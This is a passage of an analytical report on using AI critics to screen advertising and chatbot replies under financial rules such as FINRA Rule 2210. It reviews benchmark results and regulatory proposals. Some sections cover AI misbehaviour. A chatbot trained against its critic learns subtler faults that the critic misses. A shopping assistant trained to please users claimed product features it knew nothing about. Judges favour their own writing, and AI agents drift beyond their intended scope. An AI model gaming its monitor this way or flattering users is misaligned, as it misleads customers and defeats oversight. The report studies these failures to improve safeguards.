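Studies of critics usually report the catch rate, which they call recall, and precision, the share of flags that are right. Many combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate).

The most realistic test comes from the United Kingdom's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the national advertising code. For its *Pulse Report* (2025), the ASA used a large language model to screen nearly 6,000 online advertisements related to alcohol. The prompt contained the alcohol rules, examples from past rulings and principles that the ASA's experts use. The experts then reviewed every flagged advertisement and a sample of the others. The ASA estimated that the model had flagged about 65 percent of the advertisements with possible breaches, and that about 40 percent of its flags were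 correct.

The ASA judged about 2 percent of advertisements for alcoholic drinks very likely non-compliant and another 2 percent borderline. If 4 percent of all 6,000 advertisements had a possible breach, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible breach | 156 | 84 | 240 |
| Acceptable | 234 | 5,526 | 5,760 |
| All advertisements | 390 | 5,610 | 6,000 |

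Although most of the flags are wrong, the false alarm rate is only about 4 percent, and the experts have to read 390 advertisements instead of 6,000. But 84 possible breaches remain among the unflagged advertisements. They make up only 1.5 percent of those advertisements, so a sample of 500 would contain seven or eight, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the catch rate.

The model did best on clear-cut rules. For instance, it flagged "Gentle on the Waistline" as a banned health claim, and the experts agreed. It had more trouble with rules that require judgement about context. The ASA's wider monitoring system processed 60 million advertisements in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, but the AI only selects advertisements. Experts decide whether to act, according to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*.

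Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, built test advertisements from 126 ASA rulings on subjects including misleading claims and financial products. They used image generators to make ten versions of each offending advertisement, and made acceptable look-alikes by correcting the fault. Eight general-purpose models then checked the pictures against the rules. The table covers four of these models.

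| Prompted judge | Catch rate | F1 | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97% | 70 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 63 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 61 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37% | 45 | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate, because Kim and colleagues count violations for the catch rate and whole cases for F1. It is between about 50 and 57 percent for all eight models. The better models caught far more violations, but their flags were hardly more likely to be right. Stronger models have come out since, and they may do better on both measures.

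Researchers at Capital One ran the test closest to a principal's work. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes their two-stage system. The first stage selects the 50 requirements, out of 460, that best match a marketing draft, and on average it finds 89 percent of the relevant ones. The second checks the draft against each selected requirement. The researchers tested this second stage on drafts into which another model had inserted violations. Their best checker caught 74 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged about 41 percent of the acceptable cases.

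Together the two stages would catch about two-thirds of violations (0.89 × 0.74 = 0.66). False alarms are a bigger problem because they add up across requirements. A flawless draft with ten relevant requirements would receive about four false flags. The checker had only 3 billion parameters, so larger models would probably do better. A model with 1 billion parameters caught 92 percent of the violations but also flagged 92 percent of the acceptable cases, so it was no better than chance.

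The test may also have been easier than real review. After a model inserted each violation, the researchers asked the same model to confirm that the violation was there, and dropped the draft if the model did not. This check would have removed violations too subtle for that model to recognise.

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared trained classifiers with prompted judges on Chinese financial rules. Three experts labelled 1,020 pairs of customer questions and chatbot answers, and found a violation in 31 percent of the answers. The violations range from help with money laundering to breaches of consumers' rights, so only some involve misleading statements.

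| Critic | Type | F1 for answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard (8 billion parameters) | Classifier trained on financial rules | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | General safety classifier | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | Prompted judge | 64 |
| Flagging every answer | Baseline for comparison | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 23 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | General safety classifier | 19 |

A critic that flagged everything would catch every violation with a precision of 31 percent, which gives an F1 score of 47. GPT-5.1 scored 64, which is better but not by a wide margin.

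FinGuard is a trained version of Qwen3-8B, which scored 23 as a prompted judge, so training made a large difference. Some of its lead probably comes from familiarity with this kind of test case, because Dou and colleagues generated its training examples in the same way. The experts initially agreed on 87 percent of the test labels. They discussed the rest and discarded 30 pairs they could not settle, so the test leaves out the most disputed cases.

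Dou and colleagues also adapted the classifier to ten policy documents from new sources without giving it any labelled examples. This raised its F1 score from 68 to 94 on 100 questions that experts had written from those documents. All 100 questions broke a rule, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a critic that flagged everything would have scored 100. The classifier caught 52 percent of the violations before it was adapted and 88 percent after.

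### Misleading omissions and selective framing

Li and colleagues tested whether models notice when a true news headline and its picture (the preview) mislead by omission. The critic received the preview and the full article. A preview counted as misleading if it would give readers a substantially different understanding of the event than the article supports. This resembles the Fact Card problem, with the article in place of the fund's records.

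Half of the 1,000 test previews were misleading. The right-hand column of the table shows what precision would be if only 10 percent were.

| Critic | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision if 10% are misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 48% |
| The same model with reasoning | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 68% |
| The same model with reasoning | 76% | 19% | 31% |
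| OMGuard (8B, trained on explanations) | 88% | 16% | 38% |

Reasoning, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it answers, helped the small model catch more misleading previews but also caused many false alarms. For the large model, it raised the false alarm rate from 4 to 19 percent without raising the catch rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, in which a model treats a harmless difference between preview and article as a sign of deception.

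OMGuard, the researchers' own critic, first writes down what a reader would conclude from the preview and what the article supports, then compares the two. Its training examples included explanations of why a preview was misleading. The same model trained only on labels caught 75 percent and wrongly flagged only 7 percent. OMGuard therefore suits a publisher that wants to miss as little as possible, while one with few people to check the flags would do better with the simpler version.

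Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, labeled the previews, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. People who checked the test labels mostly agreed with them. But requiring the two models to agree removed the borderline cases, on which critics would probably do worse. The tested models are also open models that newer systems have surpassed.

Company reports contain a subtler version of the fault. A manager may credit rising profits to strong demand when they came from booking next year's sales early. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases from SEC enforcement records and the companies' filings. It tests whether models can identify the real source of a profit, decide whether a passage is misleading, and name the type of manipulation. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all had difficulty connecting the figures, the wording and the evidence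 of fraud.

### General critics and output classifiers

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested automated critics on computer code with planted errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, and the critics wrote comments attached to quotations from the code. The critics caught more of the inserted bugs than people paid to review code did. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs. People who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

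Researchers have since used the same method on prose. Purpura and colleagues inserted breaches of marketing requirements, and Litvak planted errors in research papers. Prose is harder to test than code in one respect, because a programmer can settle an argument about a bug by running the code, but there is no equivalent test for whether an advertisement misleads.

General safety classifiers look for broad harms such as hate speech or instructions for crime, and their results do not carry over well to financial rules. Dou and colleagues tested several classifiers on both general safety and financial content. On answers in the general safety tests, Qwen3Guard's average F1 score was 86 under the strict setting and 87 under the loose one. On financial answers, the scores were 73 and 19. The settings differ only in how they treat content labeled controversial, which apparently included most of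 the financial violations the classifier detected. A company that chose the loose setting based on the general tests would have missed most of the financial violations.

LlamaGuard3, another general classifier, dropped from 72 to 29. An advertisement can break FINRA's standards without containing anything a general classifier would call harmful, for example, by saying that an investment "pays a steady 7% income."

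### What source documents change

A critic that sees only the Alder Ridge advertisement, like a principal who has only the text, can find that the expense ratio is missing but cannot determine the true source of the fund's "income". A better model could not either, because that information is not in the advertisement.

Detecting wrong outputs is much easier when the critic has the correct answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple questions and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare nearly 59,000 responses with reference answers. Claude Fable 5.2 then examined responses that Gemini had marked wrong and judged about 3 percent of them possibly right. Even if all of those were right, Gemini would have wrongly failed only about 0.3 percent of the correct responses. Nobody audited the responses Gemini passed, so the study does not show what share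 of wrong answers it caught.

Automated critics rarely have a reference answer to check a misleading text against, but they can look for evidence. *EmeraldMind* (2025) checks companies' environmental claims against a database of their sustainability reports. A search tool finds relevant passages, and a model compares them with the claim. This can expose an advertisement that credits a whole product with a benefit of only one part.

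The search limits what the critic can catch. If the tool finds the decisive document for 70 percent of subtle faults and the critic recognises 80 percent of those, the critic catches 56 percent of the faults, and even a perfect critic could catch no more than 70 percent. Companies also write their own sustainability reports, so a fact that a company hides from its customers may be missing from the database. Likewise, a search of the Van Kampen fund's published documents would not have found the internal study of the IPOs' effect.

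A critic without enough evidence should be able to answer that it cannot tell. *EmeraldMind* warns that abstaining can distort the results, because a critic that abstains from every difficult case will look accurate on the rest. If the program releases drafts on which the critic abstains, each violation among them counts as a miss.

*AuditFraudBench*'s main test for misleading passages provides only the passage, while its test for the source of a profit also provides the original and corrected figures. Comparing the two would not isolate the effect of supplying documents, because the questions differ. There appears to be no published experiment in which critics read the same misleading advertisements with and without the firm's internal records. A firm could run one cheaply using advertisements from its own archive whose faults it discovered later.

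### Invented faults

In the ASA's trial, about six flags in ten were wrong. Some false alarms come from how the rule is written. Kim and colleagues found that models given a social-media image and the full text of a rule reported a violation that wasn't there in 12 percent of cases, and in 53 percent for rules on dangerous organisations. A picture of a protest, for instance, could trigger several rules at once.

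To fix this, they broke each rule into small factual questions, such as whether a certain object appears in the picture, and used ordinary code to combine the answers. False violations fell from 12 to 2 percent. On the advertisements, the same mid-sized model's catch rate rose from 58 to 70 percent, and its implied precision from about 57 to 81 percent.

The method works well for a rule that an advertisement must show an expense ratio in a box. It works less well for the rule that a communication must be fair and balanced, because no list of small questions fully covers the impression a page leaves on a retired saver. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their system cannot reason from precedents as an experienced reviewer would.

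Requiring quotations also helps because a person can quickly see whether a complaint has any basis when the critic attaches it to specific words, as OpenAI's did. If the draft omits something, the critic can quote the source passage that the draft should have mentioned.

A critic can also flag a misleading output correctly but give the wrong reason. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) classifies the errors that models make when they explain why a post is an undisclosed advertisement. A wrong reason wastes some time if a person makes the final decision, but a model that rewrites the draft directly from the critic's comment may change something harmless and leave the real fault in place. Li and colleagues found that the success of their headline corrections depended on the quality of the explanations.

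### Inconsistent verdicts

A critic may give different verdicts on the same text. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, 2026), models scored records of AI agents' work on ten measures, most of them ratios. When the same model scored a record twice, the two scores differed by an average of 0.00 to 0.16, depending on the measure. On two measures, this average difference was larger than the one between separate runs by the same agent. A draft that scores near the threshold may therefore pass or fail by chance.

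Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently the strongest models of late 2026 answer questions correctly. Their 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and on the main measure, a model passes a group only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try but passed only 86 percent of the groups on average. Most groups with a failure had errors on only one variant.

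These were not compliance questions, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On text alone, the nine best models met the requirement for 83 to 97 percent of the groups. Still, the result suggests that a critic could catch "you'll never have to worry about outliving your money" but miss "your savings will last as long as you do", so a planted-error test should include several wordings of each fault.

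The usual remedy is to run the critic several times and take a majority vote. If a critic catches a fault 80 percent of the time and its runs are independent, the majority of three runs will catch it about 90 percent of the time. Blocking the draft after any flag would raise that to 99 percent, but would also raise a 5 percent false alarm rate to 14 percent.

Voting across repeated runs can't catch a fault that the critic misses every time. Averaged over the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model always got wrong. If critics behave similarly, voting would address only the other half.

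Inconsistency also matters when the chatbot rewrites a draft after each flag. If the fault survives every rewrite and the critic catches it 80 percent of the time, there is a 67 percent chance that one of the first five versions gets through. The program should therefore send a draft to a person after the second or third failure.

### Errors that models share

Adding a second critic helps only if it catches violations the first one misses. Two critics that each catch 65 percent of violations would together catch 88 percent if their errors were independent. If they missed exactly the same violations, the pair would still catch only 65 percent.

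The evidence from Kelly and colleagues lies somewhere in between. In groups of four variants where at least three of the 18 models failed, an average of 61 percent of the failed attempts were on one variant. If each model's failures had been on a random variant, the figure would have been 43 percent. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the models came from three companies.

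People and models seem to have less in common in what they find difficult. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 kinds of question by difficulty for each, and the two rankings were roughly opposite, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models had trouble counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. The comparison is loose because people and models did not answer exactly the same questions. Still, it suggests that a person may complement a critic better than a second critic would, provided the person reads some of the drafts the critic has passed.

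Shared errors can also get into the tests themselves. Li and colleagues had two models label the examples and kept only those on which the models agreed. With this method, a mistake that both models make is recorded as the correct answer, and a critic that makes the same mistake is scored as right. Having people check the labels, as Li and colleagues did for the whole test set, shows how often this happens.

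Models also tend to favour their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries rated those summaries more favourably. The models they tested are old, and favouring one's own style is not the same as overlooking one's own omissions. But a chatbot that leaves out a risk because it rates the risk as unimportant may well rate it the same way when it acts as the critic.

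The tests of advertising review were not designed to detect whether a model has an advantage in reviewing output from its own developer's systems. Google's image generators made the advertisements used by Kim and colleagues, and two of Google's Gemini models had the highest catch rates. Those models may be better at reading images, but the shared origin may also have helped them.

A firm can use a critic from a different company than its chatbot. To test whether this is necessary, it could plant the same faults in replies by its own chatbot, by other models and by people, and compare the catch rates. Even two companies' strongest models do not fully agree as judges. When Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon classified the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, they named the same cause in 84 percent of cases. They differed more on whether an answer was a near miss. Claude labeled 40 percent of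 cases that way, and Gemini 32 percent.

### Training a chatbot against its critic

A developer can use a critic's verdicts to train the chatbot, rewarding replies that pass. The chatbot then learns to avoid the faults the critic catches, as intended. But a reply with a fault the critic misses earns the same reward as a reply with no fault.

In an invented example, a critic catches 95 percent of obvious faults and 10 percent of subtle ones, raises no false alarms, and blocks whatever it flags. Training almost eliminates the obvious faults, but some of the misleading content survives in a subtler form.

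| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an obvious fault | 8% | 1% |
| Drafts with a subtle fault | 2% | 6% |
| Drafts flagged | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Catch rate | 78% | 22% |
| Escape rate | 2.4% | 5.5% |

The share of faulty drafts falls from 10 to 7 percent and flags fall by four-fifths, but customers receive more than twice as many misleading replies as before. A manager who looks only at the flags will wrongly conclude that the chatbot has improved enormously. The catch rate the firm measured before training no longer applies, because the mix of faults has changed.

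Experiments have produced the same pattern with other kinds of scores. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against a scoring model that imitated a larger one. As training continued, the imitation's scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. In a more familiar case, the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained to please its users learned to claim product features it had no information about.

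A writer can also adapt to a critic without any training. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) used models to score companies' climate disclosures, then had a model rewrite disclosures to look greener while staying accurate. Judges that compared two disclosures side by side were less affected by the rewriting than judges that scored each one separately. A firm could likewise ask the critic which of two replies gives the customer a truer picture. That would help the firm choose between drafts, but if both were misleading, it would still end up with a misleading reply.

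One safeguard is for the developer to keep a second critic and a set of planted faults out of the chatbot's training. If the training critic's flags fall much faster than the second critic's, the chatbot has probably learned to satisfy the training critic. This works only if the two critics have different blind spots, so the firm should also have people read a random sample of the replies that both have passed.

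Another approach is to keep training the critic as well. Dou and colleagues had one model both write customer questions and classify them. When writing, the model was rewarded most for questions that it classified correctly about half the time, which kept the exercise difficult. The F1 score for questions rose from 84 to 90, while the score for answers, which this training did not cover, rose by less than one point.

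The procedure discarded every question that the classifier got wrong every time, because the writer might have mislabelled it. Some of those questions were probably real violations that the classifier consistently missed. A compliance expert could read the discarded questions and separate the mislabelled ones from the real violations, which would be the most valuable examples for the next round of training.

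## Approving each message or testing the system that writes it

Automated critics can read every message a firm sends, but they cannot replace the principal's approval that Rule 2210 requires. In July 2026, FINRA proposed in Regulatory Notice 26-14 to drop this requirement and let each firm decide which communications need a principal's approval in advance.

### The July 2026 proposal

Each firm would write procedures that require a qualified principal to review its retail communications and specify which categories need approval before use. FINRA lists eight factors a firm should consider. The table applies them to a hypothetical mailing from Marlow about the Alder Ridge fund and to a reply from Marlow's chatbot to a customer who asks whether the fund is safe.

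| Factor | Mailing | Chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | A fund of high-dividend shares and high-yield bonds | The same fund |
| Qualifications of whoever prepared or endorsed the text | A marketing writer's | Unclear, because a model wrote it |
| Whether it recommends an investment or promotes a product | Yes | Depends on the reply |
| Whether an affiliate or another company offers the product | Yes, if another company runs the fund | The same |
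| Whether it seems tailored to an audience or individual | Retired customers with maturing CDs | One customer |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | Yes | Depends on the reply |
| Medium and distribution method | Post, to 4,000 people | Online, to one person at a time |
| Past problems with similar material | Earlier objections to Marlow's advertising | Earlier faults in the chatbot's replies |

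The factors favor approving the mailing in advance. They are harder to apply to the chatbot, because two of them depend on what it writes. Marlow would have to classify the chatbot as a whole or have software classify each reply. The number of recipients is not on the list, although the distribution method is a related factor and firms may add their own.

A firm that does not review everything before use would have to train its staff, check that they follow the procedures, and show FINRA evidence of both on request. Firms could still approve everything in advance.

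The content standards would stay the same, and the firm would still be responsible for meeting them. A principal would still have to approve any piece before the firm files it. But firms file most fund advertising after first use, so Marlow could mail the Alder Ridge advertisement and have a principal approve it the following week.

The proposal would also delete several specific requirements for recommendations. A retail communication that recommends a security must now have a reasonable basis and disclose, for example, whether the person who prepared it has a financial interest in the security. FINRA would instead rely on the general standards and add a ban on presenting past recommendations unfairly. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest would still govern recommendations to retail customers. But a person or a critic can easily check whether a disclosure is present, and would need judgement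 to decide whether a text is fair without it. The deletions would include one of the two reasonable-basis requirements that PIABA cited against the projections amendment.

Comments closed on 11 September. FINRA does not appear to have filed the proposal with the SEC since then, so mandatory approval still applies. In October the SEC approved a separate amendment on projections, which is the change Almazora described.

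### Why AI-generated text strains prior approval

Whether a chatbot's reply needs approval depends on how many retail investors receive it and whether it recommends or promotes anything. A firm may not know either until the model has written the reply. FINRA gives this as one reason firms find the rule hard to apply to AI-generated text, and adds that speed and volume make the problem worse. Customers would expect an answer in seconds, but a principal who spent two minutes on each of 10,000 replies would need 333 hours, or about 42 working days.

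FINRA also reports a complaint that mandatory approval fits poorly with extensive use of AI to review communications. If an AI critic checks a thousand texts and a principal then approves them all with one click, the archive will list an approver who may have read none of them.

These are good reasons not to require approval of each chatbot reply. They are much weaker for a mass mailing drafted with AI, since a principal can read it as easily as one the marketing department wrote. The proposal would end mandatory approval for both.

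However, it would largely remove the current difference in treatment between stock and freshly worded answers, because firms would supervise both under similar risk-based procedures.

### FINRA's guidance on chatbots and AI reviewers

In its frequently asked questions on Rule 2210, FINRA already holds firms responsible for their communications, whether a person or an AI system generates them. If a chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest also applies. A firm can't rely on a link to correct a message that is misleading on its face, so a chatbot that calls a fund's payments steady violates the standard even if it links to the prospectus.

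FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report for 2026. The section recommends that business and technology experts formally review and approve uses of AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). FinTech Global's *FINRA warns on AI risks and off-channel use* (2026) adds that firms should document how they test a tool and what results they will accept, log its prompts and outputs, track its versions, and have people review its work regularly. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, interprets the report as calling on firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures as their use of technology changes.

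In the July notice, FINRA accepts that AI tools can be part of a reasonable system for reviewing communications, provided the firm vets, tests and monitors them. FINRA therefore already expects firms to test their systems as well as approve their retail communications, and under the proposal, testing could partly replace approval.

Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. In its 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December, FINRA warns that AI agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound invented facts as they work through a task. It suggests narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

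FINRA is also exploring AI for its own review of filings, though the notice does not describe a design or any test results. FINRA says about 40 percent of its employees already use an internal AI assistant called FILLIP each week, and other AI tools summarise investors' complaints and public comments on proposed rules. If firms and FINRA use similar models on the same advertisements, FINRA's review will be a weaker safeguard, because both models may miss the same faults.

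### Supervising the model

A model-risk specialist who commented on the proposal in a personal capacity would go further than FINRA. The specialist argues that reading a message is a reasonable control when a person wrote it, but that reading one of ten thousand messages a model wrote achieves nothing, so the firm should supervise the model.

Before using the model, the firm would test it for the faults that Rule 2210 prohibits, such as omitted risks. It would then monitor the model's live output and escalate any breach of set limits. People would read high-risk messages, such as those with performance claims, and a sample of the rest. Staff independent of the business that uses the model would challenge it, and the firm would document the model's known failures for FINRA's examiners.

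Banks already do much of this for models such as those that estimate loan losses. US bank regulators set out the practice in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, which SR 26-2 replaced in 2026. In the 2011 guidance, regulators told banks to examine the reasoning behind a model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed.

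The guidance fits chatbots imperfectly. The 2011 version defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A critic that outputs a score of 0.6 meets that definition, but a chatbot that writes a paragraph of advice may not. A firm that wants to use SR 26-2 as its standard should first check whether it covers text generators. Bank regulators wrote the guidance for banks, so many brokerage firms would be adopting it by choice.

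A bigger difference is that a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while a brokerage firm may never learn that an incomplete reply misled a customer. The firm would have to produce its own outcome data by having experts compare a random sample of replies with the source documents.

### How many tests a firm needs

Testing a model shows roughly how often it misleads, but does not clear any particular message. Suppose a firm expects to send *N* messages a year and will tolerate at most *K* misleading ones. The tolerable rate is *K*/*N*. By the same rule as for random samples of email, the number of fault-free test replies the firm needs for 95 percent confidence is

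*n* ≈ 3*N*/*K*.

| Messages a year | Misleading messages tolerated | Clean test replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 300,000 |

To limit the number of customers it misleads, the firm has to test more replies as it sends more. To keep that number to ten, it would need to test almost a third as many replies as it sends. For a million replies, that means testing about 300,000, which is too many for experts to read. A critic could check them all, but the firm would count any faulty reply it missed as clean. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble those that customers ask.

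Random testing is particularly poor at finding faults that only certain questions bring out. Suppose one customer in 2,000 asks Marlow's chatbot whether to move a maturing CD into the Alder Ridge fund, and 60 percent of the answers leave out the loss of deposit insurance. In a million conversations, 500 customers would ask and 300 would get a misleading answer. A random test of 1,000 questions has a 26 percent chance of producing a misleading answer. A tester who thinks of the CD question and asks it ten times has a 99.99 percent chance of seeing the fault.

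So testing the system can work far better than reading its messages, as long as someone anticipates the question that causes trouble. Marlow's compliance staff might anticipate it, because they have already seen the mailing to CD holders. For questions that nobody anticipates, the firm has to rely on reading real conversations.

Common faults are easier to find. If the chatbot's instructions describe the fund's payments as steady, the word will probably appear in the first few replies anyone reads, and the firm can correct the instructions for all customers at once. The specialist's claim that reading single messages achieves nothing is therefore too strong.

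For some automated messages, testing the system is enough. FINRA asks in its notice how firms should supervise factual messages that software sends without human involvement, such as account balances, price alerts and order confirmations. These messages have fixed wording, and the firm can check each figure against its own records. Once the firm has tested the template and the data feed, reading individual confirmations would add very little.

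### Changing models, prompts and facts

A test result applies to the version the firm tested. The supplier may later update the model, and the firm may edit the model's instructions or the documents it draws on. Suppose each change has a 2 percent chance of introducing a new kind of misleading reply. If the changes are independent, 50 of them have a 64 percent chance of introducing at least one.

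The firm can rerun its tests after every change, which takes little effort if a critic marks the answers. But a fixed set of questions mainly reveals the faults its writers had in mind. After a major change, such as a new model, the firm should also write new questions and have experts read some of the replies.

Replies can become false even if nobody changes the model. If the Alder Ridge fund cuts its payments on Tuesday, an answer that was accurate on Monday may mislead. So the firm needs to retest when important facts about a product change, as well as when the software does.

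Customers also influence what the model writes, as in the exchange Liang and colleagues recorded with a customer who played down a fund's risks. Single-question tests would not include such an exchange, so some tests should be whole conversations in which the customer pushes for a comforting answer.

AI reviewers also change. In *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Arroyave, who ran compliance technology at a brokerage firm and now has a consultancy, wants firms to validate these reviewers, record which version judged each message, and monitor their misses as well as their false alarms. If a firm discovers that one version misses a type of problem, it can use the record to find the messages that version cleared and check them again.

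Arroyave also points out that AI cannot review messages the firm never captured. Brokerage firms depend on vendors to capture messages from each new platform, but the firms are liable if a vendor's software fails. Arroyave suggests protecting firms that chose, tested and monitored the vendor properly. That seems fair for a sudden failure, but less so for one like IFP's, where alerts did not work properly for more than two years and the firm knew.

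Arroyave's advice on which messages people should review is less convincing. Arroyave would send slang and ambiguous language, such as "we killed that trade", to human reviewers by default, arguing that language models cannot reliably interpret it, but the letter gives no measurements to support this. Current models are probably better at understanding such idioms than at noticing missing facts, and a clearly written message can still contain a misleading omission. A firm that sent people only the oddly worded messages would miss most omissions.

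### Whose name goes on the record

Rule 2210 now requires the firm to record the approving principal's name. If a chatbot's reply no longer needed approval, the record might not name anyone.

The proposal tells firms to consider the qualifications of whoever prepared a communication. For AI-generated text, ICFDT (2026), a body that issues credentials in derivatives trading, wants firms to treat the person who validated the tool or supervised its validation as the preparer, and to record that person's name. It also wants firms to give more weight to qualifications that an independent body can confirm and withdraw.

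ICFDT discloses that it would benefit from a rule that gave weight to credentials. Its interest is direct, because one of its credentials is for professionals who oversee AI in investment work. The case for recording a name doesn't depend on that interest, because a person who must sign for a validation has more reason to do it properly. But FINRA's cases against MCAP and others show that a name proves little by itself, so the record should also state which version the person tested, which faults they tested for, and how many they found.

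ICFDT argues that a supervisor can determine every factor except the preparer's qualifications by inspecting the text, the product or the firm's records. That is true once someone has the text. But Collins raises the same question about AI-generated content as about podcasts, and asks how FINRA would judge a firm that relied on a sample. The notice does not answer this. A firm could at least sample the messages it classed as low-risk and report how many belonged in a higher class.

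### The case for keeping prior approval

ICFDT, Collins, Arroyave, Mannello and the model-risk specialist all support a risk-based standard. Industry groups had pressed for looser rules before the notice appeared. In 2025, ThinkAdvisor quoted a comment that called for a risk-based approach to advertising approvals. In March 2026, SIFMA's *Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 2210* (2026) asked FINRA to bring Rule 2210 closer to the SEC's Marketing Rule, which does not require a principal's approval. SIFMA complained that clients get different information about the same strategy depending on whether a firm deals with them as a broker or an adviser.

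State regulators have been more cautious. Their association, NASAA (2025), wanted FINRA to keep its rule modernisation "narrow and targeted" and to put investor protection first. In its letter on projections, NASAA (2026) shared FINRA's earlier concern that retail investors could misinterpret projections or rely on them too much. PIABA opposed the projections amendment altogether. These letters concern other consultations, so they are only indirect evidence of how each organisation might view the July proposal.

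The best argument for prior approval is that it can stop a misleading text before any customer sees it. Later surveillance might have caught the Van Kampen Fact Card, but perhaps not before most of the money had come in. FINRA concedes that its proposal may reduce oversight of some communications, but it expects no material loss of investor protection. Whether it is right depends on how many violations principals now stop, which nobody has measured. If 200 of 1,000 drafts violate the standard and principals catch half of them, ending approval would let through 100 more violations, unless training improved the drafts. If principals catch only a tenth, it would let through 20 more.

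Firms also have an incentive to classify material as low-risk, because approval delays sales. And a writer who expects a principal to ask for evidence may be more careful when making a claim.

However, principals who no longer had to read routine material could spend longer on the rest. They would also come across violations more often, which should help them stay alert if the experiments on rare targets apply to compliance work. Mannello, who reviews advertising for a living, expects better results when reviewers concentrate on recommendations, performance figures and complex products.

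The number of readers matters more than either side acknowledges. A principal who spends half an hour reviewing Marlow's mailing spends less than half a second per recipient, while two minutes spent reviewing a chatbot's reply protect one customer. FINRA could keep requiring approval of any single text that goes to more than, say, 1,000 retail investors, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and let firms rely on testing and sampling for individual replies.

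Firms could also help measure how well approval prevents violations. If the proposal takes effect, a firm could have principals review a random half of the pieces in a category that no longer needs approval before they are used. Experts who did not know which pieces had been approved would later read samples from both halves. If 18 percent of the unapproved pieces violated the standard but only 10 percent of the approved ones did, approval would be preventing about 44 percent of violations. About 300 pieces from each half would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

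## Which parts carry over, with a worked example

A company that screens a chatbot's replies can use most of a brokerage firm's procedure. Some parts need changing because a program writes the text and produces far more of it than people could read.

| Part | Verdict | In output screening |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Carries over | The critic works from the same text as a principal |
| Source file with each claim | Carries over | Software attaches the documents to every reply |
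| Independence of the reviewer | Needs changing | The company measures whether writer and critic share errors |
| Named accountable person | Needs changing | The person answers for the system instead of each reply |
| Risk tiers | Carry over | Software assigns the tier once the text exists |
| Template approval | Needs changing | Approval covers a prompt and a model version |
| Random checks of passed items | Carry over | Samples have to be larger |
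| Outside second reading | Needs changing | Outsiders test the system with faults the company has not seen |
| Records | Carry over | The log also holds versions, scores and rejected drafts |
| Sanctions | Do not carry over to a model | They still affect the firm and the named person |

### The standard and the source file

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a written policy and a text, and return a verdict with their reasoning. As with a prompted judge, a developer only has to edit the policy when a rule changes. That would help on 1 February 2027, when FINRA's Regulatory Notice 26-24 takes effect and some projections that a critic should flag today become acceptable.

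Trained classifiers still have an advantage where the rules are stable. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform a model that works directly from the policy. Using a larger policy-reading model may not help. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports the same F1 score, 82.9, for the 120-billion-parameter and 20-billion-parameter versions on a general moderation test. It is unknown whether the smaller version would do as well on misleading financial claims.

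A chatbot's operator can keep sources for more than charts and tables with little extra work, because the program that fetches documents for the chatbot can also pass them to the critic. But a fact missing from the reply may be in a document the chatbot never opened, so the critic should also be able to run its own searches. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports an equivalent test on computer code. A GPT-5 reviewer that could open the whole codebase and run programs found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that was given only the proposed change.

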